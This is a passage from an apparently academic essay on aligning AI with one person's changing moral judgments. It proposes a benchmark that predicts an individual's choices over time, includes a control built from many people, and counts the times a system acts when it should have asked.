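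Popularity is also a weak reason for Agnes to prefer one answer, since she wants to know what she should do, not what most people would do. A better argument for giving her a list is that it can improve her own thinking. Sorensen and colleagues cite evidence that chatbots give confident but inconsistent moral advice and that this advice sways people's judgments. An answer that sets out both considerations leaves her freer to decide. But it is little use when her father has just asked about his results and the system can't reach her.

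### Testing pluralism within one person

Existing benchmarks mostly compare a model with groups of people. A test of pluralism within one person would start by recording her judgments on several days, along with their contexts and her reasons, and would let her answer "I can't decide." The designer would withhold some of these judgments from the system and measure how well it predicted them.

The first measure would be whether the model could predict when a person's answers change. For Viktor, it should predict different answers for policy and family. The designer should compare the model's accuracy with the person's own consistency, not with a perfect score. On the divisive kidney pairs, for example, even a system that always predicted a person's usual choice would have been right only 86–88% of the time.

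It would also measure whether the system could list the considerations she finds relevant, without inventing any, and tell which cases leave her torn and which leave her indifferent. *Whose Alignment?* suggests that correct choices alone would not be enough. A system might predict that Agnes will wait until the next day because it assumes she wants to avoid an awkward phone call, when she is thinking of her father's enjoyment.

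To make sure the test concerned one person, the designer could build a second record in which each answer came from a different person, with the same number of answers on each side. If the system did equally well on both records, it would have learned what people in general say, not how her judgments fit together.

The last measure would be how the system handles a conflict. Agnes could mark the cases in which she would want it to act, wait or ask her, and the designer could count the times it acted when it should have asked and the times it interrupted her unnecessarily. LaCroix objects to alignment benchmarks in general, arguing that anyone who could measure the gap between a formula and the real goal could use that measure to write a better formula. This is less of an obstacle with one person, because she can judge many of the results herself. But her judgments may shift as she uses the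 system, so the designer should collect some of them before she sees any of its answers.
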